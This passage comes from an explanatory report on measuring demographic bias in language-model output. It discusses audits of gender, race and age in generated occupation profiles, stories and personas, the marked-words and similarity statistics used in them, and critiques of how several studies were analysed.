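where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$. It is 0 when everyone belongs to one group. Its maximum is 1 for two equal groups and 2 for four. Both measures are easiest to interpret next to the workforce's own values. In the example, the workforce and model A both have an average entropy of 0.74, although A writes too many women in every job. Entropy shows whether the output is too uniform but not who is missing from it.

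To separate a shift from an exaggeration, the auditor has to look across jobs. One way is to fit a line to the log odds:

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m}=a+b\,\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Here $w$ is the share of women in the workforce and $m$ is their share in the model's output. The equation has the same form as the earlier one for the effects of post-training, with the workforce in place of the reference model. The intercept $a$ measures the shift, which multiplies the odds by $e^a$ in every job. The slope $b$ measures exaggeration. The differences between jobs grow when $b$ is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

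| Measure over the three jobs | Workforce | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0 | +12 points | 0 |
| Average top-1 share | 73% | 76% | 81% |
| Average entropy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Multiplier of the odds, $e^a$ | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Slope, $b$ | 1 | 0.95 | 2.0 |

The regression describes both models correctly. Model A roughly doubles the odds that a worker is a woman and leaves the differences between jobs almost unchanged. Model B squares the odds, with no additional shift. A real audit needs dozens of jobs, because a line fitted to three points can easily be wrong. If every profile for a job describes a woman, the log odds for that job are infinite. Logistic regression avoids this problem because it works with the counts themselves.

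### Four models and 41 occupations

Van der Linden and colleagues presented the largest audit of this kind, the source of the finding about Hispanic housekeepers, in June 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness. They chose GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, China's DeepSeek V3.1 and France's Mistral-medium partly to see whether models from different countries have different defaults. They used the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 figures as the reference distribution. They made each request in a separate conversation at the default temperature, and the models returned each profile as a form with seven fields. DeepSeek wrote 1,000 profiles for each occupation, and the other three models wrote 10,000 each. The paper gives a total of over 1.5 million profiles, but these numbers add up to about 1.27 million.

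The models hardly varied gender within an occupation. The median top-1 share was 1.00 for DeepSeek and Mistral, so every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender. The median was 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Gemini, which still gave the same gender to more than 90% of the profiles in 20 of the 41 occupations. Average entropy ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the workforce. A designer who asks Mistral for 20 customer profiles in one occupation will usually get all men or all women.

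This uniformity limited what the researchers could compare. The Bureau publishes separate earnings for men and women in 25 of the occupations, but the models generated both men and women in only 11 to 24 of them, depending on the model. In the real figures, men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women. The median difference was zero in three of the models and $750 in Gemini. The salaries the models generate seem to depend on the occupation and not on the worker's gender.

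Models sometimes give most of an occupation's profiles the gender that is the minority in the real workforce. Across four models and 41 occupations, this happened in 27 of 164 combinations (16%). In 20 of those 27, the model wrote mostly women into an occupation that is mostly male. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women, with shares from 59% to 100%. Three of the four also made most of their chemists and doctors women.

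A count of reversals treats small and large changes alike. Women are already 46% of doctors, so a model can reverse the majority by adding only a few percentage points. In Gemini's text, women are 78% of engineers and 85% of software developers, compared with 15% and 20% in the workforce. Gemini had ten reversals, the most of any model. Van der Linden and colleagues connect this with Google's tuning for diversity, but their source is Google's 2024 post about its image generator, which is weak evidence about text from a later model.

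### Race and ethnicity

The gaps for race were larger. Averaged over all occupations and models, white workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points relative to the workforce, and Black workers by 9 points. Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12 points.

The representation ratio shows how different the two shortfalls are. According to the regression, the white share in the median occupation fell from about 79% to 47%, a ratio of 0.59, while the Black share fell from 11% to 0.3%, a ratio of 0.03. Black workers appeared in noticeable numbers in only a few jobs, such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's output. The Black shortfall in the median occupation was nearly the same in all four models, at about 11 points, so a company can't avoid the problem by switching among them.

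The average Asian surplus is misleading because it comes from certain occupations with very large surpluses, including Mistral's biologists (87 points) and DeepSeek's librarians (82 points). It could lead a reader to expect too many Asian bus drivers as well. In the median occupation, only Gemini wrote a higher share of Asian workers than the workforce has, while the other three models' shares were 3 to 4 points too low.

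Gemini spread its profiles across racial groups about as evenly as the real workforce, with an average entropy of 1.26 compared with the workforce's 1.32. The other models averaged between 0.62 and 0.83. But Gemini's racial mix did not match the workforce's, and it had the largest shortage of white workers of any model, at 44 percentage points in the median occupation. Its profiles also varied little in some strongly stereotyped jobs, such as housekeeper and cook. It made 96.0% of cooks Hispanic.

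The four average gaps add up to −11 points, rather than about zero, because the Bureau counts white Hispanic workers as both white and Hispanic. Its shares therefore add up to more than 100%, while the models nearly always gave each person one label. A model that matched the workforce exactly but labelled white Hispanic workers only as Hispanic would still appear to have too few white workers. This could account for about 11 of the 31 points by which the share of white workers fell short, which would leave a real shortage of around 20 points.

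The same overlap affects the finding on mixed-race people. Fewer than 1% of the profiles had more than one racial or ethnic label, which van der Linden and colleagues call a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity. The shortfall ranges from 10 to 40 percentage points (about 33 for cooks). But most of the people behind these figures are Hispanic workers who also report a race, as they explain in their appendix. The Bureau's occupation tables don't report how many workers are, for example, both Black and white. The models clearly wrote very few mixed-race people, but the audit can't measure how many are missing.

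### Why the figures for women have opposite signs

The paper's two results for women seem to contradict each other. The models wrote slightly too many women on average across the occupations, but 6.1 points too few in the pooled regression.

The regression result applies to one point on a fitted curve, the median occupation, where 36% of the workers are women. Exaggerating the existing imbalance is enough to lower the share of women at that point. Model B in the invented example has an average gap of zero, but if it squared the odds for a job with 36% women, only 24% of the workers it wrote about would be women. The average, by contrast, counts every large surplus in full, so Gemini's 63-point surplus of women among engineers cancels out a 6-point shortage in each of ten other occupations.

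The result also depends on the type of regression. Van der Linden and colleagues report a *robust* regression, which gives less weight to occupations far from the curve. Those probably include the reversals, such as Gemini's engineers. Gemini's share of women in the median occupation is 28% with the robust regression and 37%, slightly above their share of the workforce, with the ordinary regression in the appendix.

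The pooled figure, a 6-point under-representation of women, doesn't describe the typical model either. In the separate robust regressions, GPT-4 wrote 10.7 points too many women in the median occupation, DeepSeek 9.1 and Mistral 6.9. Only Gemini wrote too few, by 7.6.

In the ordinary regressions, none of the four models differs from 36%, the relevant comparison, by as much as two standard errors. The paper marks all of these shifts as highly significant, but its tests compare the intercept with zero, which means that women are 50% of the profiles in the median occupation.

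The evidence for exaggeration is firmer. The equation above uses the log odds of the workforce share, but the paper's regressions use the share itself, so a model that copied the workforce would have a slope of roughly 5 instead of 1. In the ordinary regressions, the slopes for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek are between 9.6 and 11.5, and Gemini's is 4.7. The first three models therefore exaggerate the differences between men's and women's jobs, while Gemini differs from the workforce mainly through its reversals.

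### How far the audit's results reach

All the profiles came from one prompt wording and a form with an ethnicity field, so the results may not apply to a short story about a housekeeper. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest checking whether "a random engineer" produces more variety than "a typical engineer". Companies have withdrawn some of the model versions they tested, so nobody can run that check on those versions now.

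The Bureau's statistics restricted the audit to two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Van der Linden and colleagues don't treat a match with these statistics as fair, and suggest that the surplus of women in high-status professions could be seen as aspirational.

All four models underrepresent Black workers, and this is probably the hardest result to explain away. The shortage appears in models from three countries and in both kinds of regression, and it is far too large to come from overlapping categories. It is still unknown whether the models that have since replaced these four show the same shortage.

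### Age in everyday stories

The form in the occupation audit had a field for age, but the published analysis covers only gender, race and salary. The best evidence on age comes from *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), in which Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 500-word stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking, making friends and rising prices. The prompts requested a story "for a person", "for a younger adult" or "for an older adult". Each model wrote three stories for each topic and prompt, making 594 in total. A model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, then estimated the main character's age in each story without being told which model or prompt had produced it.

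When the prompt gave no age, the main characters' median age was 30, and half were between 27 and 34. Only 6% were between 40 and 59, compared with roughly a third of American adults, so the representation ratio for that age range is about 0.2. The median was below 40 for every topic, ranging from 26 for career growth, employment and future savings to 38 for new technology. Topics about work can't explain the lack of 50-year-olds, though they might be expected to exclude retired people.

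Only 15 of the 198 characters in these stories were 60 or over, and Gemini wrote all 15. Gemini named the main character Arthur in 64 of its 66 stories about older adults and in 21 of its 66 stories with no stated age. Some of those 21 Arthurs were young, but Gemini may have made others older because it associates the name so strongly with old age.

When the prompt gave no age, only 24% of the stories stated one. For the rest, the model judge had to estimate age from details such as a career stage or grandchildren, and assumptions built into the model may have affected its estimates. This is less of a concern because the median age was also 30 among the stories that stated one.

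Sojib and colleagues checked the result with *text embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. In 21 of the 22 topics, all but current politics, the stories without a stated age were closer to those about younger adults than to those about older adults. This check doesn't depend on guessing ages, though the embedding software belongs to the same Gemini family as one of the tested models.

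Asking for an older or younger character still produced few middle-aged ones. All but two of the "younger" characters were under 30, and most of the "older" ones were at least 70. A publisher who wants stories about 50-year-olds would probably have to specify the age.

The study is small and used one wording in one language. "For an older adult" could describe the reader instead of the character. That ambiguity matters less for the default ages, because "for a person" doesn't suggest a reader of any particular age.

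### People invented from personality tests

A personality test gives a model even less information about demographics than a job title does. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 826 sets of answers to a 24-question test and asked for a biography of each respondent. GPT-4o had generated the answers by simulating respondents. The questions cover topics such as mood changes, worrying and cheating at games. The five models also filled in a form with fields including age, gender, sexual orientation, race, ethnicity, religion and politics. The researchers repeated the exercise ten times with each model, and the demographic shares changed little between runs.

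| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White | Most common belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% | 89% | Agnostic (91%) |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% | 99% | Agnostic (85%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% | 62% | Agnostic (99.9%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | Christian (76%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | 0.02% | 99% | Christian (61%) |

There is no reference distribution to compare these results with, because nobody knows what kinds of people would have given the simulated answers. But every model received the same answers, so the differences between models must come from the models. One model generated 826 men, and another generated mostly women. An audit of a single model could have mistaken either result for evidence of how the test answers relate to gender.

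The models differed less on other traits. Their characters were 28 to 32 years old on average, close to the median of 30 in the everyday stories, and mostly lived in large American cities. Most characters were white, the main exception being Claude's, about 35% of which were Asian. Claude and both Llama models wrote no Black characters, and fewer than 1% of the two GPT models' characters were Black. Amidei and colleagues found no Muslims or Jews in any model's output.

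They then changed the answers to give every respondent the highest possible score for *psychoticism*, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour, and left the other answers the same. The share of non-binary characters rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Llama 3.1 70B, the share of men rose from 78% to 94%, while the gender split stayed almost the same in GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model.

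Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links high psychoticism to being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models portray these identities as pathological. A milder interpretation is possible, because the questions behind the score include whether marriage is old-fashioned and whether the person would rather go their own way than follow rules. GPT-4o and Claude may associate non-binary people with unconventional opinions rather than aggression, which would still be a stereotype. Changing one answer at a time would show which questions produce the effect.

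This experiment also shows how merging labels can hide results. Under the changed answers, the share of Claude's characters who were white dropped from 62% to 6%, and 82% were labeled "other". Because that category combines every race outside the four main groups with every ambiguous answer, the published table doesn't show what replaced white as the default.

### Whether white people appear too often or too rarely

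The shortage of white workers in the occupation audit seems to contradict earlier research. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) estimated from first names that 71% to 84% of the characters in stories by five models from 2023 were white, typically 1.25 to 1.34 times the white share of the US population.

Part of the conflict comes from the reference distributions. Shieh and colleagues used a census figure of 59.3% for white people, with Hispanic people as a separate group. The labour statistics count white Hispanic workers as white, which helps to raise the white share in the median occupation to about 79%. If a model made 70% of its characters white, white people would be over-represented in one paper, at 1.18 times their census share, and under-represented in the other, at 9 points below the labour figure.

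The choice of reference can't explain everything, because the outputs also differ. In the median occupation, the regressions put the white share at 61% for DeepSeek, 55% for GPT-4, 44% for Mistral and 34% for Gemini. DeepSeek and GPT-4 are close to the census figure, so they look fairly ordinary by the standard that Shieh and colleagues used. Mistral and Gemini are well below the census figure. All four are below the 71% to 84% in the earlier stories.

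The evidence that newer models explain the difference is poor. Both studies tested a model called GPT-4, though perhaps not the same version. When GPT-4o, which is newer than the GPT-4 of 2023, invented people from personality tests, 99% of them were white. Sojib and colleagues describe the names in their stories as predominantly Anglo-American, and two of their three models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are more recent still. Their description is a remark about the study's limits, not a count, but it doesn't suggest that white characters have become rare.

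The persona audit by Cao and colleagues also found no steady change in the association between ethnicity and occupation. Their score for it fell from 1.132 in GPT-3.5 to 0.796 in GPT-4o, then rose to 1.368 in GPT-5. The score doesn't measure how many people are white, so it can't show whether that number changed.

An ethnicity field on a form doesn't by itself produce the shortage of white characters. The personality study's form asked for both race and ethnicity, and four of the five models still made at least 89% of their characters white. Naming an occupation isn't enough either. Shieh and colleagues included stories about 15 occupations, and white characters were as over-represented there as anywhere else. A form and an occupation together might have an effect that neither has alone, but none of these studies compared the combination with a story by the same model.

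How race was labelled could explain much of the remaining difference. Shieh and colleagues added up the racial probabilities of first names, ignoring the rest of the text. In the voter records they used, 74.9% of people called Sarah are white, so 100 characters called Sarah count as about 75 white women even if half of them have Asian surnames.

Counting first names can also underestimate the share of white characters. In the same records, 88.0% of people named John are white, so if a model wrote only about white people called John and Sarah, the name count would put the white share between 75% and 88%. The estimates of 71% to 84% could therefore come from casts that were almost entirely white, or from casts with many Asian and Hispanic characters who have English first names.

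A researcher could test how much the labelling matters without generating new text, because the occupation audit's profiles are public and include both names and ethnicities. They could apply the first-name method to these profiles and compare the resulting white share with the share recorded on the forms. If the first-name method also found too few white workers, the labelling would not be the main cause, and the next step would be to have one model write both stories and forms about the same jobs.

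## Measuring how people are described

A model that portrays women and men as engineers equally often can still describe them differently. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write about engineers, without mentioning gender in the prompts. The model used "empowered" and "young" significantly more often for the women, and "startup" and "technical" significantly more often for the men.

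### Marked words

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) introduced the usual method for comparing descriptions, adapted from research on political language. Linguists call a category *marked* when people mention it because it differs from an assumed default. For example, American writers often mention a person's race only if the person isn't white. *Marked words* are those a model uses significantly more often for one group than for a comparison group.

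The auditor first has the model write many personas for each group and chooses a reference group. Cheng and colleagues used white people as the reference for race and men as the reference for gender, because earlier research had found that both are the default in English web text. The auditor then counts how often each word appears in a group's personas and in the reference group's personas.

Simple ratios don't work for rare words. If a word appears three times in one set and never in the other, the ratio is infinite, even though all three uses could come from one biography. The method therefore adds a *prior*, a set of word counts from background text, to both sides:

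$$z=\frac{\ln\dfrac{c_1+p}{N_1+P-c_1-p}-\ln\dfrac{c_2+p}{N_2+P-c_2-p}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_1+p}+\dfrac{1}{c_2+p}}}$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the word's counts in the two sets, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sets' total word counts, $p$ is the word's count in the prior, and $P$ is the prior's total word count. The top line is the difference in log odds, and the bottom line estimates how much it would vary by chance. A word is marked if $z$ is above 1.96.

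Suppose "resilience" appears 40 times in 10,000 words about one group, 10 times in 10,000 words about another, and 5 times in a prior of 5,000 words. Adding the prior to each group gives counts of 45 and 15 in 15,000 words. The odds are 45/14,955 and 15/14,985, which differ by a factor of about 3, so the numerator is the log of that ratio, 1.10. The denominator is $\sqrt{1/45+1/15}$, or 0.298, so $z$ is 3.69 and the word is clearly marked. A word with three uses for one group, none for the other and one in the prior has a $z$ of only 1.24.

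The size of the prior matters a great deal. These are the scores for the same 40 and 10 uses of "resilience" with larger and smaller priors in which the word is equally common:

| Words in the prior | Uses of "resilience" in the prior | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 3.69 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 2.44 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 0.93 |

With the largest prior, a fourfold difference is no longer significant. Two auditors using different priors could therefore get different lists of marked words from the same personas, so each should report the prior along with the list.

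The formula also treats every use of a word as separate evidence. If one biography repeats "crown" 30 times, the word may look typical of the whole group. The auditor can prevent this by counting the biographies that contain a word instead of counting its uses. Because the auditor tests every word, some will score high by chance. Without a prior, about 50 of 2,000 words would score above 1.96 even if the two groups' descriptions didn't really differ.

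Cheng and colleagues applied the method to 2,700 personas written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. The prompts stated the identity, as in "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." For a group defined by both race and gender, a word had to pass two comparisons, one with personas of white people and one with personas of men.

GPT-4's marked words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky", and those for Latina women included "vibrant", "curves" and "rhythm". For Black women they included "strength" and "resilience". Middle Eastern personas often mentioned religion and headscarves. The marked words for non-binary people were mostly about gender itself, such as "identity", "norms" and "pronouns". Those for White personas were mainly plain descriptions of hair, eyes and skin.

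Some of these words appear because the prompt asks for a self-description and states a race, which makes a paragraph about looks likely. But similar patterns appeared in stories. Apart from explicit labels for the group, the marked words in stories about white people and men were neutral, such as "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and women of colour in particular were "determined" and "worked hard".

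### Why praise can stereotype

Almost nothing in these personas is insulting, so both models would have passed an audit that checked only for hostile language. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93, and none of the top marked words was negative.

Praise can still confine a group to one role. If nearly every Black woman in a set of stories is strong and resilient, the stories leave little room for Black women who are lazy, funny or bored by their jobs. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and worse health. Although that research is about the expectations women live with rather than the effects of reading generated text, it shows that a flattering stereotype isn't necessarily harmless.

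Praise can also carry an insulting implication. A job reference that says a candidate always came to work sober suggests that there was reason to doubt it. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a leading marked word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these words come from attempts to counter stereotypes. But mentioning independence only when the character is a woman still implies that it is noteworthy in a woman.

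Post-training may fail to remove flattering stereotypes. In a rating guide that OpenAI had published, the closest criterion to covering them was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class", which a flattering stereotype doesn't do. Cheng and colleagues caution that the guide was for different versions of the models, so they can't establish that this was the cause.

Lists of known stereotypes are a poor substitute for marked words. Cheng and colleagues used a list from an earlier psychological study to compare the models' Black and white personas with texts that people had written from the same prompt. The models used more of the listed words than people did, but only those that sound positive or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5 also used those words for white people, so its white personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did.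 The list also omitted "resilience" and comparisons of hair to a crown.

### When the prompt leaves out gender

Cheng and colleagues generated all their personas from prompts that stated an identity. Most users don't state one, so Mickel and colleagues developed a procedure called GAS(P) to test whether the same language appears in answers to open prompts. Its steps are to generate text, associate each answer with a group, test the differences between groups statistically and examine what they mean.

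The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on 63 occupations. One set of prompts asked for a persona or biography of someone in an occupation, such as a surgeon, without specifying gender. The other set specified that the person was a woman, a man or non-binary. A program labeled the gender in answers to the first set by comparing the numbers of male, female and neutral pronouns and titles. It was more than 99.6% accurate on texts with a stated gender, but it couldn't label about 20% of GPT-3.5's answers to the first set.

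Women appeared more often than men on average, and more often than in US labour statistics. The increase didn't extend to some manual jobs, such as plumber and carpenter. In seven occupations, including nurse, secretary and therapist, the published figures show no variation in gender in any of the three models, which for these jobs almost certainly means that every labelled person was a woman. GPT-3.5 and Llama wrote no non-binary people. GPT-4o-mini wrote none in 35 of the 63 occupations, and they exceeded their share of the US population, about 1.6%, in only 12.

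The shares for individual occupations are less precise than the paper suggests. It reports standard errors below 0.3 percentage points, but with 200 texts per occupation, the standard error of a 50% share is about 3.5 points. The published values are consistent with dividing by the number of texts instead of its square root. The general surplus of women appears across dozens of occupations, so it doesn't depend on the precision of any single share.

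Mickel and colleagues changed the marked-words method for comparing descriptions because, in their tests, it had flagged common words such as "the" and "be". Their prior gave a weight of 85% to a general collection of English and 15% to the generated text, and they rescaled the prior to suit the amount of text about each group. They call the results *calibrated marked words*.

The researchers chose the 15% by trying different values on texts about software engineers, looking for a list that had few common words and names but kept the differences related to gender. That makes the list easier to read, but it also means they partly selected the method for showing gender differences, so a threshold of 1.96 no longer has its usual meaning. It would have been safer to choose the settings on some occupations and test them only on others.

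The next step compares sets of words rather than single words. It uses embeddings of individual words, in which words with similar uses lie close together. For each word in a set $S$, the *Chamfer distance* takes the distance to the nearest word in a set $T$ and averages the results:

$$CH(S,T)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\min_{t\in T}d(s,t)$$

Let $F$ and $M$ be the marked words for women and men when the prompt states the gender. The score for a set of words from the open prompts is

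$$\Delta(S)=CH(S,F)-CH(S,M)$$

Suppose $S$ contains two words. Their nearest neighbours in $F$ are at distances of 0.3 and 0.5, and their nearest neighbours in $M$ are at 0.6 and 0.8. The averages are 0.4 and 0.7, so the score is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. A negative score means that the words are more like the model's descriptions of people stated to be women than its descriptions of people stated to be men, and a positive score means the reverse.

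This comparison was possible only where at least 10% of the answers were about women and at least 10% about men, which left fewer than 36 occupations for each model. In all of them, the words for women had negative scores and the words for men had higher ones. The difference was significant in all three models (p < $10^{-15}$). The wording of the models' biographies therefore varies with the person's gender, even within the same occupation.

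The score probably overstates how much the descriptions differ, though. Mickel and colleagues removed pronouns before calculating it, but they mention removing names only for a later analysis. The marked words for software engineers include Ava, Alice, Lucas and Nathaniel, as well as "woman" and "female". Women's names tend to lie close to other women's names in this kind of word map, so two otherwise identical biographies of Alice and Lucas would still get different scores. Rerunning the test without names or gender words would show how much of the difference remains.

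Newer models weren't clearly better or worse. GPT-4o-mini's scores were further apart than GPT-3.5's, but the p-values were 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men, and the two models had different sets of eligible occupations.

Mickel and colleagues sorted the words that models used to describe people into 1,500 clusters of similar meaning. They examined 30 clusters that recurred in several occupations in every model and were at least 50% more common for one gender. Most were more common in descriptions of women, including clusters about empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, diversity and advocacy. A cluster with "sports" and "basketball" was more common in descriptions of men. When describing software engineers, with and without a stated gender, GPT-4o-mini used words such as "barriers", "resilience" and "mentorship" for women and "code", "startup" and "gaming" for men.

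The women come across as impressive, with a PhD, awards and a degree from Stanford. Mickel and colleagues still see harm in this, because stories of exceptional women suggest that individual effort is enough to overcome unfair institutions. That interpretation is reasonable but hard to test, because an auditor could also have called it bias if the awards had gone mostly to men. The imbalance in advocacy is easier to object to because it makes fixing an unequal workplace look like women's work.

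A developer who raises the number of women without checking how they are described could spread a stereotype further. If 80% of the female engineers a model writes about have biographies about overcoming barriers, raising the number of women from 20 to 40 in every 100 engineers raises the number of such biographies from 16 to 32.

### Who gets which role

Stories with two characters can also portray groups unequally, by having one group give help and another receive it. Shieh and colleagues measured this in their 2023 collection of 500,000 stories by ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. All five models are long out of date, but few later studies of roles in stories are as large.

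The prompts covered school, work and personal relationships. Half were neutral, such as a story about two romantic partners on a date. The other half gave one character more power, as when a star student mentors a struggling one. Shieh and colleagues looked for three harms, which they call omission, subordination and stereotyping.

The representation ratio measures omission in the neutral stories. In the stories about work, the median ratio for racial minorities ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, compared with 1.34 for white characters. Across all the neutral stories, the median ratio for non-binary characters was 0.10.

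For subordination, they divided a group's share of the less powerful roles by its share of the more powerful ones:

$$R_{\text{sub}}=\frac{\text{share of the subordinate roles}}{\text{share of the dominant roles}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that characters from a group appear equally often in the subordinate and the powerful role. In the five models' stories about school, Maria was a struggling student 13,580 times and a star student 364 times, a ratio of about 37. Sarah was a struggling student 5,939 times and a star student 10,925 times, a ratio of 0.54. White women had the advantage in stories about school, and white men had it in stories about work.

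The most extreme ratios come from very small denominators. In a later summary of the study, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude wrote Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. A second star named Juan would have halved the ratio. The counts are more reliable than the ratio and still striking. Maria alone was the struggling student in about 18% of the 75,000 such stories about school.

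The wording of the prompts may have contributed. In the paper's printed examples, "American" describes only the character with more power, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". A model could infer that the second student is from elsewhere. In one story Maria has just moved from Mexico, and in another an Indian employee called Priya must adjust to American work culture. Even so, the models mostly gave the "American" a name like John or Sarah, which is itself a stereotype. Calling both characters American, or neither, would separate the effect of the wording from the models' own bias.

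Two of the researchers assessed stereotyping by reading a sample of stories, rather than by calculating a ratio, and agreed on recurring themes, such as the permanent foreigner and the white rescuer. They then counted some of the patterns. Of 13 stories that mentioned an Inuit person, 12 made that person a sick patient. Of 19 stories in which a Native American had the more powerful role, 18 were about teaching an old-fashioned hobby. The samples are small, but a word count would have missed these patterns because "patient" and "hobby" are ordinary words.

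Recent work suggests that the problem persists in newer models. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports stereotypes, erasure and one-dimensional portrayals based on characters' national origin.

### What people write about themselves

A difference between the personas a model generates for two groups doesn't show whether real people in those groups describe themselves differently. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 126 people in the United States six questions, including "Please describe yourself" and what an average day is like, and collected 756 answers.

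GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. Some prompts gave only the participant's race, and others added age, gender, or a full profile with occupation, nationality and relationship status. With 126 people, three models and four levels of detail, there were 1,512 personas.

| Group | Some of the models' marked words | Some of the participants' marked words |
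|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, Atlanta, jazz, uplift | analytical, career, tech, friendly |
| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, salsa, heritage, roots | technical, science, God, freedom |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, kimchi, parents | maths, anime, patient, games |

The reference group was white personas for the models' answers and white participants for the human answers. Race remained prominent in the models' answers even when the prompt included a full profile. The models' answers were also more positive than the human ones. On one sentiment measure, answers from Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and those from Hispanic participants averaged 0.48.

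Every prompt told the model its character's race, but the survey questions never asked people to write about theirs, so the models had a stronger cue to mention race. This matters because, in an earlier study that Cheng and colleagues drew on, people who described themselves while imagining they were Black used more stereotypes than Black people describing themselves. A language model playing a role is closer to the people who were imagining.

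The gap combines the model's tendencies with the effect of the instruction. The survey could have separated the two by asking half of the participants to describe themselves "as a Black woman" or "as an Asian man", whichever fitted. The gap is still a problem, because companies use personas as substitutes for real customers or patients, who rarely introduce themselves by race.

The answers may also differ in length. The survey asked for at least 500 words per question, or 3,000 words in total, but took no more than half an hour. Hardly anyone can write that much in that time, so many of the human answers were probably much shorter, which can affect measures of vocabulary and variety.

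### Sameness within a group

Marked words compare one group's average with another's, but they don't show how much the members of a group differ. Suppose a model uses "heritage" 100 times in 100 biographies of Asian people. The word would get the same score whether it appeared once in every biography or ten times in ten of them, but only the first set would link every person to heritage.

To measure sameness, an auditor can convert each text into a text embedding and compare all the pairs:

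$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, $e_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A low $D$ means that the texts are much alike. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used this measure, with these results when the models knew only the person's race:

| Group | Models | Participants |
|---|---|---|
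| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The participants' answers were about equally varied in every group. The models' answers were much more varied for white people than for anyone else.

The formula as printed in the paper can't produce these numbers. Two texts can point in opposite directions, but many texts can't all be opposite to one another, so $D$ can't be much above 1 for a group of this size. The published values may be twice the average. If so, comparisons between groups still hold, but the values themselves have no simple meaning.

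The study's design also explains part of the gap between models and participants. When the prompt gave only race, a model received the same instructions for every Asian persona, whereas the human answers came from 26 different Asian people. Adding the full profile raised the models' overall score from 1.621 to 1.713, still below the participants' 1.910. The gap between white and Asian personas is harder to attribute to the design, because the models had equally little information about both.

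Explicit mentions of race could explain some of the similarity among texts about the same group. If every Asian persona begins with "As an Asian American" and the white ones don't mention race, the Asian texts will be more alike even if their characters lead very different lives. An auditor should delete such phrases and recalculate the similarity. The margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole texts rather than pairs. 100 texts form 4,950 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each text appears in 99 of them, so resampling texts gives a more realistic margin.

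An earlier study, *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024), found the same pattern in ChatGPT. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were consistently more alike than texts about white Americans. Texts about women were also more alike than texts about men, but the difference was small and was consistent only among African and Hispanic Americans.

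According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), describing a group's members as all alike is particularly harmful to groups that people have long portrayed as one-dimensional. A reader who comes across ten identical white accountants has plenty of other white characters to compare them with, but may know Native Americans only from stories about dreamcatchers.

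Abstract wording is another possible sign of stereotyping. Psychologists have found that people describe behaviour in more abstract terms when it fits a stereotype ("he is punctual") than when it doesn't ("he arrived at nine"). In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) tested six models with prompts about, for example, a German who is always on time, a German who isn't, and a German who hates mice. The models' language was about equally abstract in all three cases.

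Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all of the texts convey stereotypes. But the theory predicts that expected and unexpected behaviour will be described differently, and the models described them in almost the same way. A simpler explanation is that the models write about everyone in general terms. That is a fault in a story, but abstract wording alone doesn't seem to be a good test for stereotypes in generated text.

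### Accurate and wanted differences

A model that described everyone in the same words would have no marked words and no gap between groups, but describing everyone alike can also be harmful. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) defines erasure to include giving one group the symbols of another, usually dominant, group, so that the first group's distinctive features disappear. A story about a Mexican American family in which nobody speaks Spanish or mentions a grandmother could be an example.

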